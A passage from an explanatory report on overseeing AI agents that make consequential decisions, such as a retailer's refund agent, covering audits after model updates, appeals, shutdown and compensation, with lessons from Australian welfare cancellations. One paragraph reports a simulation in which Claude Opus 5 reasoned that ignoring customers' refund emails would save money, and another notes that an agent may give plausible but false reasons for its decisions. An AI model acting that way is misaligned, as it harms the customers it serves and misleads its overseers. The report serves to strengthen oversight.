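An audit result applies only to the version of the agent that made the decisions. Ren and colleagues warn that a supplier may update its model without telling customers, so the retailer should stay on one version where the supplier allows it. A new policy, a new tool or a rewritten instruction can change the agent's behaviour just as much. Ren and colleagues also suggest monitoring which tools an agent uses, how often it acts, how large its transactions are and how often people overrule it. A sudden change in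 any of these at the refund desk would be a reason to investigate, even if nobody had reported an update.

Before switching to the new version, the retailer should run it on past requests for which the retailer knows the correct answers. It also needs some new test cases for rules that didn't exist when those requests were made.

After an update, the retailer should start a fresh audit sample rather than wait for the end of the month. Suppose an update at the end of day 20 in a 30-day month doubles the error rate. Only about 100 of that month's 300 sampled cases will come from the new version, so the chance of an alarm is about 18%. If the retailer draws 300 cases from the ten days after the update, the chance returns to 65%.

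### How an appeal should work

An audit corrects only the errors in its sample. People whose cases were not sampled depend on being able to object, a right that EU law guarantees for some decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's December 2025 report on the Australian benefit cancellations describes how the objection process can fail at almost every step.

People first need a notice they can understand. Services Australia's standard cancellation letter said the person had no reasonable excuse for missing a requirement but did not explain why the agency thought so. Information about a review appeared in small print at the end. The Ombudsman's staff watched recordings of four investigations, and in one the officer imposed a penalty without offering a review.

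The retailer could write: "The courier delivered your kettle on 29 May and you contacted us on 3 July, 35 days later. Our limit is 30 days, so we have refused your refund. If the date is wrong or something prevented you from writing sooner, reply to this email. A person will look at your case within two working days." Software should copy the dates and the clause setting the 30-day limit from the decision record, because the agent may give a plausible but false explanation if it composes the reasons itself.

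The person who hears the appeal needs fresh information, since someone reading the same file will often reach the same answer. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 reports from the companies dealing with job seekers that a job seeker had failed to meet a requirement. It overturned 27% of them after talking to the job seeker. In about a fifth of the overturned cases from July 2022 onwards, a medical condition had prevented the person from complying. In another fifth, the person had misunderstood the requirement, for example by turning up on the wrong date. In 7%, there had been no failure.

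The penalty should normally wait until the appeal is over. In the Australian "penalty zone", a reported failure suspended the person's payments at once, whereas people with fewer demerits had five working days to respond. The Ombudsman called the immediate suspension unfair, partly because people without money are in a weak position to argue, and recommended five days for everyone. DEWR accepted the recommendations that concerned it, according to its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025). Services Australia did not accept the five-day recommendation, saying that the policy was for DEWR to decide.

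If an agency waits for an appeal to be decided before it acts on a decision, some people who lose will have received money they were not entitled to. The agency can limit these losses by deciding appeals quickly. At the refund desk, the retailer could hold a disputed refund but let the customer keep her account and place orders.

Appeals should go to an inbox that the agent does not control. In one run of a business simulation by Andon Labs, Claude Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money because there was no clear penalty, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Claude paid customers $8.54 across six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won, so the refusals were not necessary for success.

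### Why few appeals do not mean few errors

Suppose the refund agent wrongly refuses 40 customers a month and 5% of them appeal, the same share of patients that Cigna expected to appeal. The retailer receives two appeals. If the errors then triple to 120, but a new website makes the appeal form harder to find and cuts the appeal rate by two-thirds, the retailer still receives two appeals and has no sign that errors have increased.

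Few people may respond even when asked directly, as happened when DEWR tried to put right the Australian cancellations. It asked 361 people for more information because its records did not show whether the cancellation had harmed them. Only 54 (15%) replied, and 37 of those qualified for compensation. DEWR later rechecked its data and recommended compensation for another 11 of the 361.

If all 361 had replied and succeeded at the same rate, about 247 would have qualified instead of 48. That estimate is probably too high, since people with strong cases have more reason to reply. But some people who had lost out would still not have replied, because after several years they had moved house or thrown away the papers they needed.

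A high success rate among appeals is therefore hard to interpret, because it may mean that the decisions were bad or that only people with excellent cases appealed. The 27% figure is more informative, because Services Australia investigated routinely, whether or not the job seeker appealed. The retailer could learn something similar by phoning a random sample of refused customers and asking for their side.

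It should also record every appeal and its result. DEWR could not tell the Ombudsman how many of the companies' decisions job seekers had challenged between July 2022 and July 2024, or how complaints about the companies had ended.

### Stopping the agent

The agent should be easy to stop and harder to restart. Anyone authorised to stop it in the retailer's register should be able to do so alone, without waiting for proof of a fault, because a false alarm only delays some refunds.

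Whoever stops the agent should cut off its access to the payment system, not just tell it to stop. They also have to find every copy and scheduled task. *Who Can Say No?* points out that an agent keeps running after the person who set it up has moved on. It cites a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations had found unapproved agents, while only a fifth had a procedure for shutting down old agents. The figures are rough because a company that sells control tools commissioned the survey.

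Somebody must then check that the harm has stopped. DEWR paused cancellations for persistent failures in July 2024, but it did not announce a pause for several other faulty penalties until March 2025, according to ACOSS. Letters about the paused cancellations also kept going out. In February 2025, Services Australia was still warning a job seeker that the next failure could lead to cancellation. DEWR did not announce the July 2024 pause publicly until later that February, and its guidelines for the companies did not mention it until about June.

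When it stops the system, the retailer should also hold every payment or refusal that has not yet taken effect. A three-day stop would leave about 1,000 requests waiting, which would take clerks 250 hours at 15 minutes each. A fixed program could meanwhile issue store credit for returns the warehouse has scanned, leaving the clerks free for the rest. The retailer should tell customers that their requests are waiting, and should not count the lost days towards any deadline.

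The owner needs evidence that the fault is gone before restarting the system. In August 2026, Duggan said DEWR would resume its paused penalties in stages, and only once he was satisfied that the software and the decision-making complied with the law. The retailer could likewise let its agent issue only store credit at first, then return to cash refunds after a clean audit.

### Finding everyone affected

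The retailer can find only some of the people affected through complaints, so it has to search its records for the rest. Ren and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented trading example. On day 1, a trading agent reads a false headline and stores the belief that a company's prospects are good. It buys shares on days 3 and 5, and a loss on day 9 prompts a review. Investigators trace the purchase back to the headline, then work forward from the headline to find both orders that relied on it. They leave an unrelated bond trade alone.

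The refund agent might similarly have saved a note that a certain kettle was out of warranty. If each record lists what the decision relied on, the retailer can find every refusal that used the note. Otherwise, it would have to recheck every decision made since the agent saved the note.

An organisation should not assume that its first list of affected people is complete. Australia's repair of cancelled income support payments began with 964 people. DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework* now invites claims from people who lost payments for refusing or leaving a job, as well as those cut off too early under the four-week rule.

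### Repairing the Australian cancellations

DEWR handled part of the first repair well by searching its own records and recommending compensation for 603 people without asking them for anything. By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received a total of A$872,964, an average of about A$1,445 each.

The Ombudsman nevertheless found the approach unfair. DEWR did not contact the people affected until June 2025, 11 months after it had paused the cancellations. Its first letter did not say when the cancellation had happened or why, and the letter that confirmed compensation did not give the amount. Anyone who had also paid late fees or borrowed money had to make a separate claim, and by December nobody had made one. It is hard to believe that none of the hundreds of people on low incomes who went without four weeks' money had further losses. The Ombudsman objected to making people search for old evidence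 because of the agency's own mistake.

DEWR has since changed its approach. Under its *Principles of compensation*, it sends an invitation when it is unsure whether someone qualifies, does not ask for information it already holds, and lets people claim all their losses at once. It has also funded a legal support organisation to help claimants. A written statement is usually enough to claim the lost benefit, and further losses of up to A$250 need little evidence. DEWR aims to decide within 90 days, and people can ask for a review.

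This answers most of the criticism, but everyone now has to apply, whereas the first repair paid most people without a claim. If only 15% respond, as in the earlier request for information, most of those who qualify will receive nothing. Some caution may be justified, since the two-day error under the four-week rule probably made no difference to many people, and paying A$1,445 to all of the estimated 300,000 would cost more than A$430 million. DEWR could pay automatically where its records show a loss and invite claims from the rest.

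The choice is easier for the retailer. Suppose its agent misread a clause and wrongly refused $40 refunds to 500 customers a month for three months. Refunding all 1,500 would cost $60,000. If the retailer asked them to claim and 15% did, it would pay $9,000 and keep the $51,000 it owed the other 1,275. It already has their payment details, so it should send the refunds with a message that explains the mistake and asks about any other losses.

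Honest customers whom the agent overpaid by mistake had no reason to doubt the payment and may have spent it. The retailer should usually bear the loss, since it chose to let the agent pay without sign-off.
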